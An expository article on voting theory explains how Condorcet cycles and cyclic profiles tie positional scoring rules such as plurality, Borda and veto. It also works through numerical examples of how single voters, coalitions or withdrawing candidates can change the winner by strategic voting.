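# Condorcet cycles and the manipulation of positional scoring rules with many alternatives

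## What are scoring rules, Condorcet cycles and manipulation?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Much of it concerns voting rules, and positional scoring rules are among the simplest. Each voter ranks the alternatives, each place on the ballot earns a set number of points, and the alternative with the most points wins. Voting of this kind has two long-known problems. The first is that majority preferences can form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle, so that whichever alternative wins, most voters would have preferred a particular other one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described these cycles in 1785. The second problem is manipulation, since a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a ranking that doesn't match her true preferences. A proof from the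 1970s shows that no reasonable voting rule is free of this problem.

### Ballots and points

An election has *m* alternatives and *n* voters. The alternatives may be candidates, budgets, restaurants or sites for a bridge. Each voter holds a ranking, a strict order of all the alternatives from best to worst, and *abc* stands for the ranking with *a* first, *b* second and *c* last. Three alternatives allow 6 rankings, four allow 24, and ten allow 3,628,800. A profile is the list of all voters' rankings. Scoring rules are anonymous, so only the number of ballots of each kind matters, not who cast them, and "3 *abc*, 5 *acb*, 7 *bca*" is enough to describe a profile.

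For *m* alternatives, a scoring vector (s₁, s₂, ..., sₘ) gives the points for each place on a ballot. The points never increase from one place to the next, and s₁ must exceed sₘ, since otherwise every election would end in a tie. An alternative's score is the total number of points it receives from all voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines three of the standard rules this way. Plurality uses (1, 0, ..., 0), so only first places earn points. Under *k*-approval, each of the first *k* places earns one point. The Borda count uses (*m*−1, *m*−2, ..., 1, 0). The fourth standard rule, veto, gives one point for every place but the last, so each voter in effect votes against one alternative.

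Only the relative gaps between the points matter. Adding the same number to every entry of the vector raises every alternative's score by the same amount, so (3, 2, 1) always elects the same alternative as (2, 1, 0). Doubling every entry doubles every score, which doesn't change the winner either.

Here is the fifteen-voter profile from above, 3 *abc*, 5 *acb* and 7 *bca*, under each rule:

| Rule | Vector | *a* | *b* | *c* | Winner |
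|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (1-approval) | (1, 0, 0) | 8 | 7 | 0 | *a* |
| Borda count | (2, 1, 0) | 16 | 17 | 12 | *b* |
| Veto (2-approval) | (1, 1, 0) | 8 | 10 | 12 | *c* |

The same ballots produce three different winners, depending on the scoring rule. An alternative that no voter puts first wins under veto because only three voters put it last.

With three alternatives, *k*-approval is always either plurality or veto. With four, 2-approval differs from both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two voters rank the alternatives *adbc*, two rank them *bdac* and one ranks them *cabd*. Plurality ties *a* and *b* at two points each, and veto ties them at five each. Under 2-approval, *d* wins because four of the five voters rank it second, though none ranks it first.

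### Majorities and Condorcet's discovery

An alternative wins a majority comparison against another if more voters rank it higher. A Condorcet winner wins this comparison against every other alternative. In the fifteen-voter profile, *a* beats both *b* and *c* by 8 to 7, so *a* is the Condorcet winner, but neither the Borda count nor veto elects it.

The Borda count goes against the majority here because an alternative's Borda score equals the total number of votes it gets in all its pairwise comparisons. Alternative *a* gets 8 + 8 = 16. Alternative *b* gets 7 + 10 = 17, because its 10 to 5 win over *c* more than makes up for its narrow loss to *a*. No scoring rule always agrees with the majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that Peter Fishburn proved in 1974: for every *m* of three or more, there is a profile with a Condorcet winner in which every scoring rule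 gives at least *m*−2 other alternatives a higher score.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, this was one of the two main insights of Condorcet's 1785 *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*. The standard example, which is simpler than Condorcet's own, has three voters with the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Two of the three prefer *a* to *b*, two prefer *b* to *c*, and two prefer *c* to *a*. The majority's preferences therefore form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle, even though each voter ranks the alternatives in a consistent order.

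Condorcet called such results "contradictory systems". In passages published in translation by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), he treats them as a sign that the voters' opinions are uncertain, and he spent several pages of the essay on a procedure for finding the candidate most likely to be the right choice despite them. Modern writers worry more about stability. Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, points out that under majority rule any choice from a cycle is unstable, because some voters have the power to replace it with one they prefer.

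### A cycle is not the same thing as a cyclic profile

The ballots *abc*, *bca* and *cab* have a second property, which is easily confused with the first. Each ballot comes from the one before by moving the top alternative to the bottom. Rankings related in this way are called cyclic permutations of one another, and a ranking of *m* alternatives has *m* of them, counting itself. For *abcd* they are *abcd*, *bcda*, *cdab* and *dabc*. A cyclic profile contains the same number of copies of each cyclic permutation of a ranking.

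Every cyclic profile with three or more alternatives produces a Condorcet cycle. Each alternative ranks above its successor on every ballot except those that begin with the successor, so it wins that comparison by a ratio of *m*−1 to 1. A profile that is not cyclic can also produce a Condorcet cycle. Suppose ten voters cast these ballots: 3 *abc*, 3 *bca*, 3 *cab* and 1 *cba*. Majorities prefer *a* to *b* by 6 to 4, *b* to *c* by 6 to 4, and *c* to *a* by 7 to 3. In a cyclic profile all alternatives have equal scores, but here the Borda count gives *a* 9 points, *b* 10 and *c* 11.

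A block of cyclic ballots inside a larger electorate also doesn't guarantee a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces an 81-voter profile from Condorcet's essay: 30 *abc*, 1 *acb*, 29 *bac*, 10 *bca*, 10 *cab* and 1 *cba*. Majorities prefer *a* to *b* (by 41 to 40) and both to *c*, so there is no cycle. Yet the mathematician Donald Saari noticed that 33 of the voters form two cyclic profiles, one with ten copies each of *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and the other with one copy each of *acb*, *cba* and *bac*. Without those voters, the remaining 48 (20 *abc* and 28 *bac*) prefer *b* to *a* by majority. Including the cyclic blocks therefore changes the majority winner from *b* to *a*, while the Borda count elects *b* with or without them. Saari takes this as an argument for Borda. Defenders of the Condorcet winner reply that *a* would still beat any challenger head-to-head.

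### Manipulation

A voter manipulates an election when she reports a false ranking and this elects someone she prefers to the candidate who would have won if she had voted honestly. The term implies no wrongdoing. In the 2000 American presidential election, for example, many voters who ranked the third-party candidate Ralph Nader first voted for their second choice, typically Al Gore, hoping to defeat a candidate they liked less. The definition applies with the other ballots held fixed, and analysts usually assume that the manipulator knows them.

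The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example of manipulation under the Borda count. Five voters hold the rankings *cdba*, *bacd*, *acbd*, *acdb* and *dcab*. Honest voting gives *c* 10 points, *a* 9, *d* 6 and *b* 5, so *c* wins. The third voter, whose ranking is *acbd*, prefers *a*. She already ranks *a* first, but she can move *c* to last place by reporting *abdc*. This lowers *c* to 8 points, and *a* wins with 9. The honest profile has no Condorcet cycle, since majorities rank *a* over *c* over *d* over *b*. The misreport therefore elects the Condorcet winner, which honest voting under the Borda count did not.

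A coalition manipulates when several voters misreport together and all of them prefer the new winner. A group can sometimes manipulate an election that no single voter can. In the fifteen-voter profile, the Borda count elects *b* with 17 points against 16 for *a*, but the three *abc* voters prefer *a*. If one of them reports *acb*, *b* loses a point and ties with *a* at 16, so whether one voter is enough depends on how ties are broken. If two of them do so, *a* wins with 16 points against 15 for *b* and 14 for *c*.

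### Breaking ties

Scoring rules often produce ties. Papers on the subject usually break them with an order of the alternatives fixed before the vote, and the tied alternative highest in that order wins. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a linear tie-breaker. In the fifteen-voter election, one *abc* voter can manipulate the result alone if the order places *a* before *b*, but no single voter can if it places *b* before *a*.

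A rule is neutral when it treats all alternatives alike, so that renaming them on every ballot renames the winner in the same way. Scoring rules are neutral if they may return a tie, but breaking ties by a fixed order favours some alternatives over others. An anonymous rule that must always choose a single winner cannot avoid such favouritism. Suppose an anonymous and neutral rule chose *a* as the only winner from *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Rename *a* as *b*, *b* as *c* and *c* as *a* throughout. The ballots become *bca*, *cab* and *abc*, the same three as before, so *a* must still win by anonymity. But *b* must win by neutrality, a contradiction. On a cyclic profile like this one, a single-winner rule must therefore use something other than the ballots to choose the winner.

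Results about manipulation can change with the way ties are broken. In *Ties Matter*, Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon note that a well-known early paper, which found many common rules easy to manipulate, in effect assumed that ties are broken in favour of the manipulator's preferred candidate. To keep their results from depending on the tie-breaking order, Berker and colleagues count a scoring rule as safe against a given kind of manipulation only if it is safe under every such order.

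Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe a plurality election with three voters in which ties break alphabetically. Voter 1 ranks *a* first, voter 2 ranks *b* first, and voter 3's true ranking is *cba*. If everyone votes honestly, each alternative gets one point and *a* wins the tie, the worst result for voter 3. If she ranks *b* first instead, *b* wins. The example doesn't specify the lower places on the other two ballots. The honest ballots form a Condorcet cycle if those two are *acb* and *bac*, but *b* is a Condorcet winner if they are *abc* and *bca*. Voter 3's misreport works equally well in both cases because lower places earn no points under plurality.

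### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved, independently of each other, that examples like these are no accident of the rules chosen. Conitzer and Walsh state the theorem for rules that return exactly one winner for every profile, with at least three alternatives and no restriction on the rankings that voters may hold. Any such rule has at least one of three properties:

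- It is dictatorial: there is one fixed voter whose favourite wins in every profile.
- It is imposing: at least one alternative wins in no profile at all.
- It is manipulable: in at least one profile, at least one voter gains by misreporting.

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) limited the result to systems without chance and derived it from a more general theorem about game forms, which are games without the players' valuations of the outcomes. He showed that only a trivial game form can guarantee each player a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do) for every valuation she might have. A voting rule that nobody could manipulate would give each voter a dominant strategy, which is to submit her honest ranking.

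Gibbard's own version of the voting theorem is slightly stronger than the one above. As quoted in Vlek's *Allan Gibbard*, it covers any non-dictatorial scheme with "at least 3 possible outcomes", even if some alternatives can never win. The difference matters when alternatives outnumber voters. Suppose three voters use veto on ten alternatives, with ties broken alphabetically. They can veto at most three, so one of the first four alternatives always wins. Because the other six never can, the rule is imposing, and the version with three properties doesn't show that it is manipulable, but Gibbard's does.

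His version applies to every scoring rule with a fixed tie-breaking order, given at least three alternatives and two voters. Let the order begin *x*, *y*, *z*. Suppose every voter ranks *z* first, one voter ranks *x* last and another ranks *y* last. Then *z* has the highest possible score, *x* and *y* score less because s₁ exceeds sₘ, and *z* wins any tie with the remaining alternatives because it comes before them in the order. Similar ballots elect *x* or *y*, so at least three outcomes are possible. There is also no dictator, because the rule is anonymous. If one voter were a dictator, every voter would be, which is impossible when they disagree.

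The proof shows that a manipulable profile exists, but not which profile it is, how common such profiles are, or what feature of the ballots makes a misreport beneficial. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) treats the frequency of manipulation as a separate problem that needs a probability model of the voters. Berker and colleagues sort the research since the 1970s into work on how hard manipulation is, how much voters gain from it and how frequent it is.

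A single voter can manipulate the five-voter Borda election above, even though it has no Condorcet cycle. But cycles are a plausible cause of some manipulation. When majority preferences form a cycle, a majority prefers some particular alternative to whichever one wins. In a cyclic profile the scores are also tied, so one ballot can be enough to elect that alternative. How much of the manipulability of scoring rules comes from cycles, and does the answer change as the number of alternatives grows?

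## Why does a cyclic profile leave every scoring rule tied?

A cyclic profile ties every scoring rule because each alternative takes each place on the ballot equally often. The four cyclic permutations of *abcd* show the pattern:

| Ballot | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
| 2 | *b* | *c* | *d* | *a* |
| 3 | *c* | *d* | *a* | *b* |
| 4 | *d* | *a* | *b* | *c* |

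Each alternative appears once in every position across the four ballots. Alternative *a* earns s₁ from the first ballot, s₄ from the second, s₃ from the third and s₂ from the fourth. Alternative *b* earns s₂, s₁, s₄ and s₃, which add up to the same total. In general, with *m* alternatives, each one scores s₁ + s₂ + ... + sₘ from one copy of the cycle and *t* times as much from *t* copies. The four ballots above give every alternative 1 point under plurality, 2 under 2-approval, 3 under veto and 6 under the Borda count. The tie doesn't depend on points decreasing down the ballot, so even a rule that gave the most points for third place would produce one.

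Symmetry also explains the tie, even for rules that don't use points. Renaming each alternative as the next one in the cycle leaves the profile unchanged. Any scoring method that treats voters alike and alternatives alike must therefore give neighbours in the cycle the same score, so all the alternatives tie.

The same renaming turns the comparison of *a* with *b* into the comparison of *b* with *c*. By symmetry, *a*'s margin over *b* must equal *b*'s margin over *c*, but neither margin has to be zero.

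### Majorities grow with the number of alternatives

Those margins are large. Take an alternative *x* and the alternative *y* that comes *d* places after it in the cycle. Every ballot ranks *x* above *y* except the *d* ballots that begin with *y* or with an alternative between *x* and *y*, so (*m*−*d*)/*m* of the voters prefer *x* to *y*. With five alternatives in the order *abcde*, four voters in five prefer *a* to *b*, three prefer *a* to *c*, two prefer *a* to *d*, and one prefers *a* to *e*. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) tabulates the same tallies for any number of candidates.

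The strongest majority is the one between neighbours, where *d* is 1:

| Alternatives | Share of voters who prefer an alternative to the next one | Rivals that a majority prefers to any given alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 1 |
| 5 | 80% | 2 |
| 10 | 90% | 4 |
| 100 | 99% | 49 |

With a hundred alternatives, whichever one wins the tie, 99% of the voters prefer the one just before it in the cycle.

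Requiring more than a simple majority can prevent cycles when there are few enough alternatives. Suppose that one alternative can replace another only if at least *q* of the *n* voters prefer it. In 1979 the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura found the smallest number of alternatives at which a cycle can occur under each such requirement. Theorists now call this the Nakamura number, and for this kind of rule it is *n*/(*n*−*q*), rounded up.

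Cyclic ballots show why the requirement fails at that number. If *m* is at least *n*/(*n*−*q*), we can divide the voters into *m* groups of at most *n*−*q* and give each group a different cyclic permutation of the same ranking. When *a* comes just before *b* in the cycle, only the voters whose ballots begin with *b* rank *b* above *a*, so at least *q* voters prefer *a* to *b*. The same holds for every pair of neighbours in the cycle.

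With fewer alternatives, no cycle can form. At most *n*−*q* voters oppose each step in a cycle. If there are fewer than *n*/(*n*−*q*) steps, then fewer than *n* voters in total oppose any of them, so at least one voter agrees with every step. Her preferences would then form a cycle, which is impossible for a ranking.

Among 100 voters, a threshold of 67 allows a cycle with 4 alternatives, a threshold of 90 with 10, and a threshold of 99 with 100. Only unanimity prevents cycles for any number of alternatives. These results show when cycles are possible, not how often they occur, and restrictions on the voters' rankings can rule them out. One such restriction is single-peaked preferences, where the alternatives lie along a shared line and each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. *Unifying voting theory from Nakamura's to Greenberg's theorems* (Saari,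 2014) gives a common explanation for this restriction and Nakamura's result.

### What cyclic ballots add to an electorate

Few electorates consist only of cyclic ballots, but many contain some. A cyclic block gives every alternative the same number of points, and scores add up ballot by ballot, so any differences in the totals come from the other voters. *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (Saari, 2022) gives an example with 70 voters: 25 *abc*, 23 *bca* and 22 *cab*. Of these, 66 form 22 copies of the cycle, and the other four are 3 *abc* and 1 *bca*.

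| | All 70 voters | The 66 in the cycle | The other 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (*a*, *b*, *c*) | 25, 23, 22 | 22, 22, 22 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Borda (*a*, *b*, *c*) | 72, 71, 67 | 66, 66, 66 | 6, 5, 1 |
| Veto (*a*, *b*, *c*) | 47, 48, 45 | 44, 44, 44 | 3, 4, 1 |
| *a* against *b* | 47–23 | 44–22 | 3–1 |
| *b* against *c* | 48–22 | 44–22 | 4–0 |
| *c* against *a* | 45–25 | 44–22 | 1–3 |

Four voters determine the ranking under every scoring rule. Three of them prefer *a* to *c*, but with the block included, a large majority prefers *c* to *a*, which creates a Condorcet cycle.

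Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, built a complete account of three-alternative elections on this kind of separation. He writes a profile as six numbers, one for each possible ranking, and splits it into four parts:

- The kernel part has equal numbers of all six rankings. It ties every scoring rule and every majority comparison.
- The basic part is where all methods agree. Every scoring rule gives the same ranking, and the majorities match it.
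- The reversal part comes from ballots paired with their opposites, such as *abc* with *cba*. It changes no majority margin and no Borda difference, but it does shift other scores. Those two ballots give *b* no points under plurality and one each to *a* and *c*, while under veto *b* gets two points and the others one each.
- The Condorcet part adds copies of *abc*, *bca* and *cab* and removes equally many copies of *acb*, *cba* and *bac*, or the reverse. It changes the majority margins and no score difference under any scoring rule.

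*Mathematical structure of voting paradoxes* (Saari, 2000) extended the positional half of this theory beyond three alternatives. *Mathematics and Voting* (Saari, 2008) explains that, for any number of alternatives, adding one copy of each cyclic permutation never changes the ranking under a scoring rule but can change the majority rankings.

With three alternatives, a formula in Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, makes the split exact. Let *M* be the number of voters with the rankings *abc*, *bca* or *cab*, minus the number with *acb*, *cba* or *bac*. Zwicker calls this the spin. The margin by which voters prefer *a* to *b* is then

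(*M* + 2 × (*a*'s Borda score − *b*'s Borda score)) / 3,

and the formulas for *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* have the same form. In the 70-voter example every ballot belongs to the same cycle, so *M* is 70, and *a*'s margin over *b* is (70 + 2)/3 = 24, which matches 47 minus 23. Now keep the Borda scores at 72, 71 and 67 but let the spin vary. The margin of *c* over *a* is (*M* − 10)/3, so majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* only if *M* is above 10. If *M* is below −8, they form the opposite circle. Between those values there is no cycle. The Borda scores alone therefore can't reveal whether a cycle exists.

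Zwicker also points out that even a single ballot has spin. The ballot *abc* adds one vote for *a* over *b* and one for *b* over *c*, and subtracts one for *c* over *a*, which averages to a third of a vote per pair around the cycle. Larger differences in Borda points outweigh this spin, which is why no individual voter has cyclic preferences. When the ballots *abc*, *bca* and *cab* are added together, their differences in Borda points cancel and their spins add up.

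A profile can tie under every scoring rule without containing a cycle. In the profile *abcd*, *dcba*, *badc* and *cdab*, each alternative again takes each place once, so every scoring rule ties. But each ballot's exact opposite is also in the profile, so all six majority comparisons are 2–2. The possibilities are narrower with three alternatives. In *Symmetry of Nonparametric Statistical Tests on Three Samples*, Bargagliotti and Saari restate a theorem from the 1999 paper: if two different scoring rules both give a complete tie and at least one majority comparison is not tied, then the profile consists of cyclic ballots plus equal numbers of all six rankings. The three majorities then form a cycle with equal margins.

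More alternatives leave more room for cyclic effects. An election with *m* alternatives has *m*(*m*−1)/2 majority margins. Saari splits them into a part in which margins add up consistently (*a*'s margin over *c* equals *a*'s over *b* plus *b*'s over *c*) and a part made of cycles. The consistent part has *m*−1 dimensions, meaning that *m*−1 numbers can describe it, and it determines the Borda ranking. The cyclic part has (*m*−1)(*m*−2)/2 dimensions and no effect on Borda differences. It accounts for 1 of 3 dimensions with three alternatives, 36 of 45 with ten, and 4,851 of 4,950 with a hundred. These figures count the independent ways cycles can occur, not how strong they are in any real electorate. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) traces the mathematics to the theory behind Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, and credits H. Young with first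 applying it to voters' preferences in 1974.

Saari concludes that scoring rules are right to treat a cyclic block as a tie and that majority voting is wrong to count it. He argues that *abc*, *bca* and *cab* produce the same majority tallies as three imaginary voters with circular preferences, two who prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, and one who prefers the opposite in each case. Because majority voting uses only these tallies, it discards the information that real voters have consistent rankings. The weak point of this argument is that cyclic ballots balance only over the full list of alternatives. If one alternative drops out, the same preferences no longer produce a tie.

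### What happens when one alternative withdraws

Suppose *d* withdraws from the four-alternative cycle. The ballots *abcd*, *bcda* and *cdab* become *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, which is a complete cycle on three alternatives. The fourth ballot, *dabc*, becomes a second copy of *abc*. The complete cycle gives everyone equal points, so the extra ballot decides the election. The same thing happens whichever alternative leaves:

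| Withdraws | Remaining ballots | Borda scores | Plurality scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *bcd*, *bcd*, *cdb*, *dbc* | *b* 5, *c* 4, *d* 3 | *b* 2, *c* 1, *d* 1 |
| *b* | *acd*, *cda*, *cda*, *dac* | *c* 5, *d* 4, *a* 3 | *c* 2, *d* 1, *a* 1 |
| *c* | *abd*, *bda*, *dab*, *dab* | *d* 5, *a* 4, *b* 3 | *d* 2, *a* 1, *b* 1 |
| *d* | *abc*, *bca*, *cab*, *abc* | *a* 5, *b* 4, *c* 3 | *a* 2, *b* 1, *c* 1 |

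In each case the Borda count gives a strict order that starts with the alternative after the removed one in the cycle. Plurality gives the same winner but leaves the other two tied. Under veto, when *d* is removed, *a* and *b* tie at 3 points and *c* has 2. The extra ballot produces a full strict order only if each place earns fewer points than the place above it.

For general *m*, withdrawing one alternative turns each copy of the cycle into a complete cycle on the other *m*−1 alternatives plus one extra ballot. That ballot starts with the alternative that followed the withdrawn one in the cycle and ends with the one that preceded it. With 400 voters and four alternatives, withdrawing *d* leaves 100 extra *abc* ballots, and the Borda scores of *a*, *b* and *c* become 500, 400 and 300.

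The voters' opinions of the remaining alternatives haven't changed, so the majorities among them are the same as before. Starting from four alternatives, *a* ties 2–2 with *c*, and there is no cycle. Starting from five, the majority cycle survives. If *e* leaves *abcde*, the Borda scores are 9, 8, 7 and 6 for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, but three of the five voters prefer last-placed *d* to the winner *a*. The conflict between the Borda ranking and majority preference gets worse as the cycle gets longer. After one withdrawal from a cycle of 100 alternatives, 98% of the voters prefer the last-placed alternative to the Borda winner.

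A candidate can sometimes gain by withdrawing. Suppose each candidate shares the ranking of the voters who put her first, so that *d*'s own ranking is *dabc*. If she stays in the race, the tie-breaking order picks the winner. If she withdraws, her second choice *a* wins under plurality or the Borda count, so she gains whenever the tie would have gone to *b* or *c*. In a cycle of *m* alternatives, *m*−2 candidates would gain by withdrawing alone. The exceptions are the candidate who wins the tie and the one just before her in the cycle, whose second choice already wins. This is not manipulation in the usual sense, because no voter misreports a preference.

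Her rivals may respond by withdrawing too. Once *d* has left and *a* is winning, *b*, whose ranking is now *bca*, would prefer *c* to win. If *b* also withdraws, *a* and *c* tie at two votes each, and *b* gains if the tie-breaking order favours *c*.

Under plurality, a candidate's withdrawal can change the ranking of the others even when the majorities contain no cycle. In a 30-voter example from Saari, *A* has 9 votes, *B* 8, *C* 7 and *D* 6. If *C* drops out, two of *C*'s voters move to *B* and five to *D*, and the order reverses to *D* 11, *B* 10, *A* 9. Yet the majorities in this profile are consistent, with *D* over *C* over *B* over *A*. Under the Borda count, according to Saari, the ranking of the remaining candidates can change when one leaves only if the profile has a cyclic part.

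## What can one voter or a small group do when a cycle levels the scores?

When every alternative has the same score, the tie-breaking order decides the winner, and one voter can change the result by changing her ballot. Suppose five voters cast the ballots *abcde*, *bcdea*, *cdeab*, *deabc* and *eabcd* under the Borda count with alphabetical tie-breaking. Every alternative has 10 points, so *a* wins. The *bcdea* voter ranks *a* last. If she reports *ebcda* instead, her next-to-last choice *e* rises to 13 points, *b*, *c* and *d* fall to 9, and *a* stays at 10. Then *e* wins, which she prefers to *a*.

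A single voter can manipulate the outcome in any cyclic profile under every scoring rule except veto. Some voters always rank *w*, the alternative that wins the tie, in last place. One of them can move her next-to-last alternative to the top and keep the others in order. The raised alternative gains s₁ − sₘ₋₁ points, *w* still gets sₘ from her, and the others each drop a place, so none of them gains. The raised alternative therefore leads alone whenever s₁ exceeds sₘ₋₁, which holds for every scoring rule except veto.

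### The best result one voter can get

Most voters can get a better winner than their next-to-last choice, but their options are limited because a misreport moves points between alternatives without changing the total. Suppose the scores start level. If they are still level after the misreport, the tie-breaking order picks *w* again. If they aren't, the new winner has more than the average score, and since every alternative started at the average, it must have gained points. So no voter can change the winner to an alternative to which she already gives the maximum, s₁. The best she can do is elect the highest alternative on her ballot that gets less than s₁ from her, as long as she prefers it to *w*, and she does this by moving it to the top.

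For the five-alternative cycle, with *a* winning the tie, the best each voter can do alone is:

| Honest ballot | Plurality or Borda | 2-approval | 3-approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *abcde* | no gain | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| *bcdea* | elects *c* | elects *d* | elects *e* | no gain |
| *cdeab* | elects *d* | elects *e* | no gain | no gain |
| *deabc* | elects *e* | no gain | no gain | no gain |
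| *eabcd* | no gain | no gain | no gain | no gain |

Under plurality and the Borda count, every voter who ranks *w* third or lower can elect her second choice. These voters make up a third of the electorate when there are three alternatives, 80% when there are ten and 98% when there are a hundred. Under *k*-approval the share is (*m*−*k*−1)/*m*, which is zero for veto.

A complete tie is enough for this argument, and cyclic ballots are one way of producing it. The ballots *abcd*, *dcba*, *badc* and *cdab* also tie all four alternatives, without a Condorcet cycle, and allow the same move. With alphabetical tie-breaking *a* wins, and under the Borda count the *dcba* voter can elect *c* by reporting *cdba*.

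It matters whether the manipulator's ballot is already part of the tie. *Asymptotic collusion-proofness of voting rules* (Dey and Narahari, 2013) studies new voters who join an election after the others have voted. A newcomer to a complete tie has no reason to lie under plurality or the Borda count, because her honest ballot makes her favourite the sole winner. A voter inside the tie can only rearrange points already in the totals, so lying can get her at most her second choice.

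### Why no coalition gains under veto

The argument about totals also shows that no coalition of any size can manipulate veto at a complete tie. Suppose a coalition changes the winner from *w* to *x*. Then *x* must have gained points. Under veto, an alternative gains a point only when a voter who ranked it last now ranks another alternative last, so at least one member of the coalition honestly ranks *x* last. She prefers *w* to *x*, so she has no reason to take part, and the group doesn't count as a manipulating coalition. The proof holds for any number of alternatives and any tie-breaking order.

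Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy (2020), in *Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules*, prove that under veto no coalition can ever elect the alternative with the lowest score. Everyone who prefers that alternative to the winner already gives it a point, so its score can't rise. It could win only if all the others lost points, which is impossible because the total is fixed. In a complete tie every alternative has the lowest score, so none can replace the winner. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) makes the same observation about veto. For every other scoring rule with whole-number points, it constructs elections in which a coalition makes the lowest-scoring alternative win, once the electorate and the coalition are large enough.

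### How far one ballot can move a gap

Real electorates rarely tie exactly, so the next thing to know is how large a lead a few voters can overturn. Suppose a voter prefers *x*, in place *p* on her ballot, to *y*, in place *q*. Honest voting puts s_p − s_q points between them. The most she could put between them is s₁ − sₘ, by reporting *x* first and *y* last. The difference is her swing:

(s₁ − sₘ) − (s_p − s_q) = (s₁ − s_p) + (s_q − sₘ).

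Pritchard and Slinko use the second form in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*. It separates what a voter can add to *x* from what she can take away from *y*. Under *k*-approval, a voter has a swing of 1 if she approves both alternatives or neither, and 0 if she approves only *x*. Under the Borda count, the swing is (*m*−1) − (*q*−*p*), so a voter who ranks the two side by side has the largest swing, *m*−2, and one who ranks *x* first and *y* last has a swing of 0.

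The voters who care least about a choice between two alternatives can influence it most by misreporting their preferences, because their honest ballots use so little of the scale. A Borda voter who ranks *x* just above *y* puts one point between them, however many alternatives there are, but she could put as many as *m*−1 points between them.

| Alternatives | Largest possible gap on one ballot | Swing of a voter who ranks the two side by side | Swing as a share of the largest gap | Such voters needed to overturn a 120-point lead |
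|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 121 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 41 |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 89% | 16 |
| 50 | 49 | 48 | 98% | 3 |

*k* such voters can overturn a lead of fewer than *k*(*m*−2) points and turn a lead of exactly *k*(*m*−2) into a tie. The last column assumes that no third alternative keeps *x* from winning. With fifty alternatives, three such voters can overturn the lead that 120 honest voters would create by ranking *y* just above *x*.

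Under any other scoring rule, the best-placed voters have at least as large a swing as under the Borda count. If points are scaled so that first place earns 1 and last place 0, a voter who ranks *x* just above *y* has a swing of 1 minus the gap in points between those two places. The *m*−1 gaps on the ballot add up to 1, so at least one is no larger than 1/(*m*−1), and the voter at that gap has a swing of at least (*m*−2)/(*m*−1). Only the Borda count, whose gaps are all equal, keeps every swing down to that level. Plurality and *k*-approval give some voters a swing of 1.

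In a cyclic profile, these swings are very uneven. Take an alternative *x* and the one just after it in the cycle, *y*. All the voters who prefer *x* to *y* rank them side by side, so under the Borda count each has the maximum swing of *m*−2. The few who prefer *y* to *x* rank *y* first and *x* last, so their swing is zero. Only the majority that would like to replace *y* with *x* can therefore exaggerate its preference.

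### An electorate of 530

In an electorate of 530 voters, 100 hold each of the five cyclic permutations of *abcde*, and the other 30 hold the ranking *eabcd*. Under the Borda count, the 500 voters in the cycle give every alternative 1,000 points. Those 30 voters add 120 for *e*, 90 for *a*, 60 for *b*, 30 for *c* and nothing for *d*, so *e* wins and *d* comes last, 120 points behind.

This is the worst result for the 100 voters with the ballot *abcde*. They rank *d* just above *e*, so each can raise *d* by 3 points relative to *e* by moving *d* to the top. If 41 of them report *dabce*, *d* gains 123 points and beats *e* by 1,123 to 1,120. With 40, *d* and *e* would tie at 1,120.

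The same voters can do nothing for their favourite, *a*, even though it trails *e* by only 30 points. They already rank *a* first and *e* last. Nobody else prefers *a* to *e*, so no coalition of any size can elect *a*. Between these extremes, a better result takes a larger group:

| New winner | Points behind *e* | Swing per *abcde* voter | Voters needed | Ballot they report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
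| *a* | 30 | 0 | impossible | none |
| *b* | 60 | 1 | 61 | *bacde* |
| *c* | 90 | 2 | 46 | *cabde* |
| *d* | 120 | 3 | 41 | *dabce* |

A group of 41 voters can get only its fourth choice elected, while a group of 61 can get its second. The lowest-scoring alternative is the easiest to elect, and the runner-up cannot be elected.

The opposite happens in large electorates where all rankings are equally likely. Pritchard and Wilson's *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* proves that the smallest coalition that can change the result there can do so in favour of the runner-up. The proof takes a coalition that elects some other alternative and swaps that alternative with the runner-up on every member's ballot. This works only if the electorate contains enough voters with the swapped rankings, as a large random electorate almost certainly does. But the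 530 voters hold only 5 of the 120 possible rankings, and none of them ranks *a* just above *e*.

The same electorate can be manipulated in different ways under other rules. Under plurality, *e* has 130 votes and the others have 100 each. A group of 31 *abcde* voters can elect *b*, their second choice, by ranking it first, which gets them a better result with fewer people than under the Borda count.

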